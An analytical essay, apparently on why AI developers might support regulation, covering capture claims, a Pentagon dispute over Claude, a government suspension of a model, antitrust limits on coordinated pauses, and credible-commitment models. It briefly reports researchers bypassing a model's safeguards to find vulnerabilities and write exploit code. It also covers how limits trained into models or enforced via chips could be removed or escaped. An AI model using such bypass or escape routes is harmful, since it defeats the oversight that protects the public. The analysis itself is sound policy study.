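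In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mills (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that the calls for safety look like a disguised scheme to let "market-dominant" labs write the rules. Gomez competes with those labs, so he also has an interest in the outcome. Mills also notes that the price and scarcity of advanced chips already keep most startups from developing frontier models. If entering the market takes billions of dollars in chips, a few million dollars in audits will rarely determine whether a company can enter.

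Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. As in the earlier race between two companies, being ahead would explain Anthropic's support, with no fear of disaster involved, only if the rule made the leader noticeably more likely to win.

### Exemptions for smaller companies

Amodei answered the charge on X in August, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. His main example was SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, which he said does not cover companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also favoured stricter tests for the most advanced models, and a speed limit that would hold back the best models but not those catching up.

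An exemption like this removes the large firm's gain in the example of the large and small firms. The small firm pays nothing and stays in business, while the large one loses whatever it spends on compliance. A speed limit that applies only to the best models lets newcomers catch up, so it would not work like Buchanan and Tullock's quota either. Anthropic would probably lose part of its lead under such a law.

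SB 53 exempts less than Amodei's description suggests. A company below $500 million that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must still publish a report about the model and tell the state about serious incidents, though it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. But O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) estimate in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that this much computing cost roughly $100 million in 2023. Few startups spend that much on training, and one that does can probably afford to write a report.

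Startups nevertheless dispute that revenue thresholds spare them, according to Frazier's *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), which gives no figures. One possible reason is that large developers pass their expenses on to the startups that build on their models, but the effect is probably small. In August, Kahn put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion. If a law cost the company $100 million a year, passing on the whole expense would raise its prices by about 0.15 percent.

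The same $100 million would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that had just reached $500 million. A fixed cost is therefore most threatening to medium-sized challengers that are about to lose their exemption. Some may avoid growing to keep it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many French firms have just under 50 employees, and several labour regulations begin at 50. A law could reduce this problem by phasing in its duties.

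A bank or hospital might also require every supplier to run the tests that the law demands only of large ones. An exempt startup would then have to pay for the tests or lose the sale. This is the most plausible version of the complaint, but it would need evidence from contracts, and the small banks' mistaken prediction is a reason to wait for that evidence before accepting it.

### Open models

OpenAI answers the charge by arguing that duties should depend on what a model can do, not on the size of the company, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI says a national framework should cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and should not be used to restrict open models.

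This concession is some evidence that OpenAI does not mainly want to weaken competitors. Open models are the cheapest alternative to what OpenAI sells, so they would be an obvious target for a company with that aim. A rule that removed them would let closed developers charge more, much as the large firm could when its competitor shut down.

But exempting open models conflicts with the safety argument. Open models are only about four months behind the leading ones, so a capability dangerous enough to regulate in January may reach them by May, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that users can customise until few safeguards remain. A government would then have to either extend the rule to open models, which would revive the accusation of regulatory capture, or leave the same danger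 unregulated.

A threshold based on capability also covers more companies as the technology gets cheaper. Regulators could raise it every year so that it covers only the leaders, but this makes sense only if the danger comes from being ahead rather than from a particular ability. That may be true of AI that speeds up its own development. It is much less plausible for help with biological weapons, which is as dangerous from a company that lags behind as from a leader.

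### Letting AI do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually take opposite sides on regulation, argue that AI will make many rules cheap to follow. Future systems could test other models for dangerous abilities, look for security flaws, write reports and answer regulators' questions. Lower fixed costs would help small companies most. In the earlier example, if automation cut the compliance cost from 25 to 5, the small firm would stay in the market and the large firm would lose 5 instead of gaining 35.

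One proposal is that some laws should take effect only when automated tools can check compliance accurately and at low cost. An example is a ban on exporting models that would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking a model for this now takes human experts, whom a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The ban would therefore begin a month after the government found a tool that misses at most 1 percent of dangerous models, wrongly flags at most 1 percent of harmless ones, and is available to every covered firm for at most $10,000 per model.

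O'Keefe and Frazier accept that their proposal leaves a gap if AI that helps to make pathogens arrives before AI that reliably detects the danger. They also name expenses that automation cannot remove, including guards for data centres, tests that need human participants and any required waiting period. Better software would not shorten the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes.

However, a developer with more chips and researchers has more to lose from each day of delay, so large developers can't simply absorb waiting periods, the requirement that automation helps least. The bigger worry is that the best automated tester might come from Anthropic or OpenAI. A small developer would then have to buy the tool from a competitor and perhaps show it an unreleased model. O'Keefe and Frazier want a competitive market for compliance tools and suggest that regulators might wait until there are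 several suppliers.

### A gain is not a refutation

In March 2026 Sacks conceded that Anthropic might have ideological motives but said that its plan was a form of regulatory capture "regardless", because it favours big companies, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). This is a fair point about effects, since a law that ruins a company's competitors does the same damage whether the company's reasons for requesting it were sincere or cynical. Europe's data protection law raised Google's market share although Google had not designed it for that purpose.

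The fact that a company gains from a rule doesn't show whether the danger it addresses is real. Whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon depends on the AI, not on who profits from a law against it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally. The bootleggers' profits weren't evidence about whether drinking was harmful, but they were a good reason to read the law closely. People who profit from a rule may shape its details, as Mattel's permission to test its own toys suggests.

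*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports a test of motive that Sacks proposed in September: companies worried about the pace of development could slow down without the government's permission. A company that doesn't slow down may still be sincere because, as in Gan's model, a company that fears a catastrophe can lose by slowing down alone and still gain from a rule that slows everyone. By Sacks's standard, Anthropic's recent six-week delay in training a model is some evidence of sincerity, though a short delay is a small sacrifice.

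### Telling the motives apart

A company's support for a rule is evidence of its motive only if companies with one motive are more likely to support the rule than companies with another. If companies that fear a catastrophe and companies that want weaker competitors each had a 90% chance of backing a testing law, their support would not help distinguish them. But if companies that fear a catastrophe had a 40% chance of backing a limit on the leader alone, and companies that want weaker competitors had a 5% chance, support for that limit would multiply the odds that a company fears a catastrophe by eight.

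| Issue | If the developer fears a catastrophe | If it wants weaker competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Supports limits on the most capable model, even when only it has one | Wants the same duties for companies far behind |
| Cost of compliance | Welcomes cheap public tests and fees that grow with a company's size | Prefers an expensive process with the same price for everyone |
| Newcomers | Lets them start work without a licence below a danger threshold | Wants a licence before they can start |
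| Who sets the standards | Accepts a body that it does not fund or sit on | Wants seats for itself and other leaders |
| After losing the lead | Still supports limits on speed | Loses interest, or asks for limits on the new leader only |

The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei's support for exemptions and for limits on the best models fits the middle column, as do two positions that thezvi quotes from his November essay: that states should remain free to pass stricter safety laws, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted a comfortable monopoly would probably ask for the opposite on both. Drawing on years of covering companies, Albergotti also judged that Anthropic's leaders are not faking their concern (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025), but this is one journalist's impression.

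Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the Frontier Act and says it reads as if business interests had won. He argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's theory, because a weak law would burden competitors very little. It suggests a simpler motive, to keep Anthropic's own burden light.

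Sacks also claims that Anthropic's lobbyists ask for something different from what Amodei advocates in his essays. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him asking whether Amodei is unaware of what they "have been pushing for", but gives no example. Anyone with the lobbyists' drafts could check this claim by comparing the thresholds, exemptions and approval procedures in them with those in the essays. The drafts are better evidence than the essays because a company can safely praise a limit on itself when it expects Congress to reject it.

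## Predictable government and permission to cooperate

A law that restrains an AI developer can also limit what officials may do to the developer, so a company may want such a law even if it doubts the danger the law is meant to address and the law doesn't affect its competitors. A law can also let competitors make agreements that would otherwise be illegal.

### Data centres that cannot be moved

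A company that has spent billions on data centres negotiates from a weak position afterwards, because it can't get the money back. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One party pays for something that is worth much less outside a particular relationship, and the other then demands better terms. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed it in private contracts in 1978. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon had described a political version, in which governments offered mining and oil companies generous terms and changed them once the companies had invested.

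Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build, will earn 150 after running costs, and could be sold for 40. Before building, the company would accept a government share of up to 50. Once the centre is built, the company will keep running it as long as it receives more than the resale value of 40, so the government can take almost 110. A company that expects this doesn't build, and the government gets nothing. If the government could bind itself to take no more than 30, the company would build and make a profit of 20, and the government would get 30. As with England's lenders, the government benefits from being unable to break its promise.

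A ban on the company's models can do the same damage as a tax. If a ban would leave the company with only the resale value, this data centre is worth building as long as the chance of a ban is below about 45 percent. One that would earn only 110 stops being worthwhile at about 14 percent. A company that fears arbitrary orders therefore drops its least profitable projects first, so it invests less before it stops investing altogether.

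Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in five countries in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994). They concluded that investors need limits on what the regulator may do, obstacles to changing those limits, and an institution that enforces them. A published rule with clear tests and a right of appeal reassures a developer only if it meets these conditions. In 2026, the US government's dealings with AI companies mostly did not meet them.

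### The Pentagon and Claude

The Department of Defense's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes was part of a wider change to its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the change in January, that on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th. Hegseth responded that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

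Both sides could complain of hold-up. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, and the department then demanded new terms. But the department had also come to depend on a supplier that could refuse certain uses. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, US forces were still using Claude for strikes on Iran in March, after the ban, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

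Hegseth based the supply-chain risk label of 3 March on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the results differed. One law requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". A federal court in California set aside the designation under that law on 27 August, because Anthropic had only been enforcing the limits in its contract, and in good faith. The other law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits this description. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's intentions but thought the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

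Anthropic therefore had written tests and a right of appeal, but they helped only a little. The surviving designation is much narrower than Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, barring Claude only from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it. But the appeal was slow. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington court refused in April to pause the designation, although it expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm". An order of 6 March had given the department at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that period ended on 2 September, three weeks before the court ruled on the appeal.

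A statute defining which military uses of AI are allowed might have prevented the quarrel, although it could have settled the question against Anthropic.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies but has no published threshold to check it against.

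The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But it also leaves agencies' other legal powers intact and gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government. A later president can revoke it, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The current order therefore fails all three of Levy and Spiller's conditions.

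### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyberdefence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

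According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, which is slightly longer than the two weeks in the headline of Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Commerce relied on export control law, not the executive order. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined group of countries, such as Russia and China, and a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. But it covered nationals of every foreign country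 and identified no military use. The essay also argues that answering a prompt may not be an export, since the user never receives the model's weights or code.

Rozenshtein (2026) wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the letter became public. He found the use of export law at least plausible on its face, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

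The facts are also in dispute. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Sacks said this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran this test itself, but if the result is right, the government switched off one company's model for an ability also found in models its competitors were still selling.

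Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. Some of this continued existing work, so the government didn't necessarily extract all of it, but a company can hardly bargain for long while its newest product is switched off.

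### GPT-5.6 Sol and the meaning of voluntary

OpenAI announced its next model on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the preview to a small group of partners at the government's request and doesn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 partners and that the release took place under the executive order. OpenAI says only that it shared information about who was taking part. It also says that it was still helping to develop the order's framework, which wasn't due until 1 August, so the restriction rested on OpenAI's consent.

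It is hard to say how voluntary that consent was. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer facing such a threat is already partly bound, but it has no stated test to pass and no promise of release if it passes.

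### Why officials want discretion

The government has reasons for keeping its discretion. A new model may have an ability that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, and "is informed" letters take effect without the months of public comment that a new regulation requires. Officials may not want to publish a threshold if it would reveal which attacks they fear most. Military commanders also have reason to worry about software that might refuse an order during an operation, and the Washington court accepted that fear as reasonable. Kessler defended the Fable 5 letter as the result of the government's own risk assessment and said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

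These are good reasons to act quickly and sometimes secretly, but weaker reasons to withhold the evidence from the company concerned or to restrict one model while similar ones stay on sale. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone.

### A certain wait or a possible order

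A developer doesn't always do better under a known rule, because occasional interference can cost it less than a regular inspection. Suppose a model earns 1 unit of income a day for 200 days before a successor replaces it. If a rule delays every release by 30 days for inspection, the developer earns 170. If officials instead suspended every model for 19 days, as they did with Fable 5, the developer would earn 181. If they suspended only one model in four, it would earn about 195 per model on average.

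Lost sales can reverse this result. A business with a model built into its products must find a substitute within hours if the model disappears, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies after the order to identify every system that might call on a restricted model. If fear of another suspension makes customers buy 13 percent less, the average of 195 falls to the 170 that the developer would earn under the rule. Nobody has published a figure for such losses. The example also assumes that a suspension ends after 19 days, which Anthropic couldn't have known on 12 June.

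The Frontier Act's emergency power over models, by contrast, is limited. The commerce secretary would first have to make a written finding of the danger. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer would get a rapid hearing at which the government would have to prove its case, and the secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk.

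This is much closer to what Levy and Spiller recommend. A narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards would probably not meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. But officials who wanted to avoid the hearing might give a different reason for an order, such as the military-intelligence uses that Commerce cited in June. The protection would therefore depend on whether courts allowed this.

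In June, Anthropic asked for a government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A developer that has just lost its newest product for 19 days has an obvious reason to want such a process, whatever it believes about catastrophic risk.

### Permission to slow down together

Competitors that want to slow down together face another legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement by the leading developers to delay their models would restrict what customers can buy. A company that breaks this law can be fined $100 million or more, its customers can sue for three times their losses, and its executives can go to prison.

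Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. European law carries a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pause for safety might help the public, whereas that agreement hurt it, but both are agreements to hold back technology.

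| What competitors might do together | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a speed limit | Very low, since the courts generally protect joint lobbying |
| Share ways of bypassing safeguards, and how to fix them | Usually low |
| Agree on how to rate the severity of such bypasses | Usually low if each company decides how to respond |
| Agree to delay models or limit training | High |
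| Agree on prices during a pause | Almost certainly illegal |

Anthropic is already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on severity ratings, which don't limit what anyone sells. The antitrust risk is greatest for agreements that would slow the race. In the earlier example of a two-company race, the leader's payoff is 8 higher if both companies slow down than if they race. If losing an antitrust case would lower its payoff by 40, the leader will refuse to slow down once it thinks the chance of losing is above 20 percent. Even if it takes the risk, it can't sue a rival that cheats, because courts don't enforce illegal agreements.

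Congress has allowed competitors to cooperate in narrower cases. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that competing suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar exemption for AI developers could let them coordinate a pause that officials had approved, while price-fixing stayed illegal.

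An exemption would make an agreement legal and probably enforceable, but every developer that mattered would still have to sign it. It also wouldn't bind competition authorities abroad. A common rule in a statute avoids the first problem, because each company has to obey it whether or not its competitors consent. Supervision matters in either case, since a pause also lets companies keep selling old models at high prices, and a group that wanted to form a cartel could ask for the same exemption.

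### One federal law in place of many state laws

Developers also want protection from differing state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and other states may follow with different definitions and deadlines. Congress can override (preempt) such laws, and developers may accept federal duties in return. Suppose the federal duties cost a developer $10 million a year and each state law costs $2 million. The developer gains from the exchange if it would otherwise face more than five state laws. It might accept the exchange with fewer if it fears one will be much harsher than the rest.

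Preemption without federal duties has little support in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Frontier Act would combine preemption with federal duties, including yearly audits for large developers and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. It would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate how people use AI.

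Opponents think even this could be a bad deal for the public. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no law or proposal yet requires a developer's precautions to be adequate for the danger. It recommends that Congress override state law only in a narrow area, and only after adopting strong, enforceable federal standards. It also recommends letting injured people sue a company that has obeyed the federal rules.

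Another objection is that nothing in the Frontier Act makes its preemption of state rules depend on the federal duties it creates. If a court struck down the bill's reporting requirements, for instance as compelled speech, the ban on similar state rules might survive, and no government could then require the reports.

A developer that only wants fewer duties would welcome that outcome, but one that wants outsiders to trust its promises might not, because state officials can enforce a rule when federal officials lose interest. State officials are part of the reason OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company.

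## Whether a rule still binds a developer that has pulled far ahead

Officials can enforce a rule against a developer only while they are strong enough to do so. If the developer is growing quickly, everyone who deals with it can see that officials may lose that strength, and some may take preventive action by attacking or sabotaging the developer before it becomes too strong to resist. A developer that fears this has a reason to want limits that will still hold once it is strong.

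### The peace that the weaker side fears

Fighting destroys things that two sides could have divided, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that a rising state can't bind itself to the generous terms it may offer today. It will want more once it is stronger, and no court above the two states can stop it. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, it does so because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

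German leaders in 1914, for example, feared that a stronger Russia would press its interests harder in the Balkans. Russia might have gained by promising not to, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in coups and civil wars. Even when neither side is mistaken or malicious, bargaining breaks down if one side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus the two sides could share by not fighting.

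### A strike now or less later

Suppose a leader and a rival have 20 units to divide this year and 100 over all later years. If they fight, the fighting destroys a fifth of whatever is left to divide, and the winner takes the rest. Each has an even chance of winning a fight this year, but next year the leader's chance will be 80 percent.

If the rival strikes now, it expects half of 96, or 48. If it waits, it will have a 20 percent chance of winning 80, which is worth 16, so the leader will then offer it only 16. Even if the leader also hands over all of this year's 20, the rival ends up with only 36, so it strikes now. The leader also gets 48 on average, and the fighting destroys 24.

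Both could do at least as well as they would after a strike if they split this year's 20 equally and the leader promised to leave the rival 38 later. The rival would get 48, just enough to stop it from striking, and the leader would get 72. But next year the leader could cut the 38 to 16 and keep the other 22, so the rival won't believe the promise unless the leader would lose at least 22 by breaking it. The leader loses nothing from that penalty if it keeps its word, and it ends up 24 better off because the penalty prevents the strike. Fearon adds that a rising state can even gain by giving away some of its new strength.

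The table shows how the necessary penalty changes with the leader's future strength. In the last column, an outside enforcer threatens a penalty of 50, which the leader may be strong enough to escape.

| Leader's chance of winning next year | What the rival gets later without a rule | Smallest penalty that protects the promised 38 | Highest chance of escape at which a penalty of 50 still works |
|---|---|---|---|
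| 70% | 24 | 14 | 72% |
| 80% | 16 | 22 | 56% |
| 90% | 8 | 30 | 40% |
| 100% | 0 | 38 | 24% |

A stronger leading developer can gain more by breaking its promise, so the penalty must be larger and harder to escape. But the developer's strength also makes it more likely to escape the penalty.

These figures depend on who makes the demands. Here, as in Fearon's model, the leader takes everything that peace saves, and the rival strikes if it expects the leader's chance of winning to rise above 65 percent. In Powell's version, the declining side keeps the savings, so the rival would strike only if it expected that chance to rise above 90 percent.

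A leader that is already far ahead doesn't need the rule. If its chance of winning is 90 percent today and will be 100 percent next year, a strike is worth less than 10 to the rival, and the leader can prevent it by handing over 10 of this year's 20. A developer may therefore want a rule while others can still hurt it and want to get rid of the rule a year later.

### Making restraint believable

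In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States, which might obtain very powerful AI well before other countries. Some people think this could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every contest indefinitely. Rival governments might attack to prevent this, so Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten their survival.

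They describe two problems that such an advantage would make worse. The first is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look small later. Losing $20 billion would ruin most companies now, but would be only 2 percent of a year's profit for a company earning $1 trillion. The second is the type shift problem, in which intentions can change. New leaders may take over, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

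Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal with a stronger device, the foreclosure guarantee.

| Device | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise makes a later breach expensive, for instance by damaging the promiser's reputation | A dominant power may no longer need a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | The promiser spends something now and can't recover it | An aggressive power would also pay |
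| Instalment cost | The promiser takes on future payments that it must make whatever it does | An aggressive power would also pay |
| Reducible cost | The promiser pays now and gets the money back if it keeps its word | The sum may be too small, or a dominant power may take it back by force |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The promiser makes a breach very difficult or impossible | It is hard to build and hard for others to check |

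In the example of the leader and the rival, a sunk cost fails as a sign of goodwill because a dishonest leader would pay more to make the gesture than an honest one. A leader that intends to keep its promise gains 24 by avoiding a strike. One that intends to break it gains 46, because it ends up with 94 instead of 48. A reducible cost avoids this problem because only a leader that breaks its word loses the money.

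Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible when everyone is certain that one country alone will gain such power, though many policies combined with technical breakthroughs might make it credible. Credible restraint is easier when rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would abuse one. Suppose the rival in the example sees an even chance that the leader's strength will rise to 80 percent or stay where it is. Waiting is then worth 28 to the rival in later years instead of 16, and the leader can prevent a strike by handing over this year's 20, without any binding promise.

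Rivals that expect to catch up also need less reassurance, because the promise only has to last until they do.

### When the rising power is a company

A company can make credible promises more easily than a state can, because it is subject to courts and a government that can impose a large enough penalty for breaking them. This holds for as long as the government is able and willing to impose that penalty.

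If officials expect to lose control of a developer, they have a reason to break it up, nationalise it or ban its models while they still can. The American government showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw a model within hours. A developer that accepts limits on its future conduct gives officials less reason to act early, provided they trust those limits to last.

Foreign governments are harder to reassure. A company can promise not to help attack another country, but its government might later buy its models or take them over. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked Google DeepMind's achievements to American state power. They also note that the US government awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company may therefore become a target because of what others expect its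 government to do. To protect itself, it would need a limit that also binds its government. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense suggests how hard it is to get one by contract.

### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance to disable the project rather than rely on the rival's promises, because the rival might either succeed or lose control of its AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

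In their account, a state could start by spying on a developer's messages and then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or power plants, and finally bomb them. Defence would be difficult. Building data centres deep underground could take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the projects would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

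The threat of a foreign attack on their data centres gives developers a reason to accept inspection. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that serve customers. A company whose data centre could become a target gains if inspectors can show foreign governments that it isn't building anything they would attack.

A company's gain depends on how likely sabotage is. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to claim that the risk of war is significant before one state develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree widely about the likelihood of preventive conflict and place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, as one precedent. Most analysts attribute it to the United States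 and Israel, which had less to fear from Iranian retaliation than the United States and China would have to fear from each other. The United States also didn't attack the Soviet nuclear programme before the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, although it was then the only country with nuclear weapons.

### Who could undo the limits

A developer can't run its models without chips and electricity, so outsiders who control these could stop it even if it ignored the law. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes international agreements that set a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to verify how all computing power above that amount is used, which requires tracking AI chips. The paper analyses only whether this is technically feasible and leaves out the legal and commercial obstacles that a dominant developer would be well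 placed to exploit.

The developer could escape this control by making its own chips and electricity, by learning to do the same work with fewer chips, or by winning over the government that controls the supply. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction. American users could reach them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to retake the chips by force before the host could destroy them. A company couldn't easily retake them without its government's help. But the host could also seize the chips for its own reasons, so a developer that used this arrangement to reassure others would expose itself to hold-up.

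Divided authority within the company is easier to arrange and easier to undo. Some nuclear weapons have locks that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. Patell and Guest point out that these locks restrain individuals, not the military as a whole. Similarly, a board or trust with a veto can stop a chief executive from acting alone, but not a company whose leaders agree. Shareholders may be able to remove this check, as they can at Anthropic. The company can also offer the veto holders more for their consent as its prospects improve.

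A developer could instead build the limit into its models by training them to refuse to help attack other countries. This would be a foreclosure guarantee if it worked reliably, but training doesn't yet make models refuse every forbidden request. The developer could also remove some kinds of safety training cheaply, as can anyone who has a model's weights. Outsiders would have to check that nobody had altered the model and that the developer had no secret one.

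Even a reliable limit on one model might not last. The model could help build a successor without the limit, or help invent a weapon that works without AI. Chips that enforce the limit themselves would be harder to bypass, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such chips could take several years to develop. A limit that nobody could remove would also be dangerous if it preserved a mistake in the model's goals.

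A leading developer will agree to a rule only while it still needs one, so the rule has to come early. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. This would help governments that can't yet agree on a complete set of rules.

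Adopting a rule early doesn't keep it in force, though. A legislature can repeal a statute, and a dominant developer would have plenty of money to lobby for repeal. The rule therefore also needs an enforcer that the developer can't outgrow or win over.

### Inspection against a growing stock of chips

The enforcer must also notice a breach in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that agree to pause AI development while continuing safety research. One country is six months ahead of the other. Either can secretly resume development, so each needs to detect a breach soon enough to restart its own programme before the other gains a decisive lead.

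The pause stops AI progress but not chip purchases, and computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waited a year to cheat, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though the visible gap between the two countries would stay the same.

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time is about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep the chance at 32 percent. Monitoring eventually uses up everything they gain from the agreement. In the main case, this happens after 18.9 months.

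| Case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
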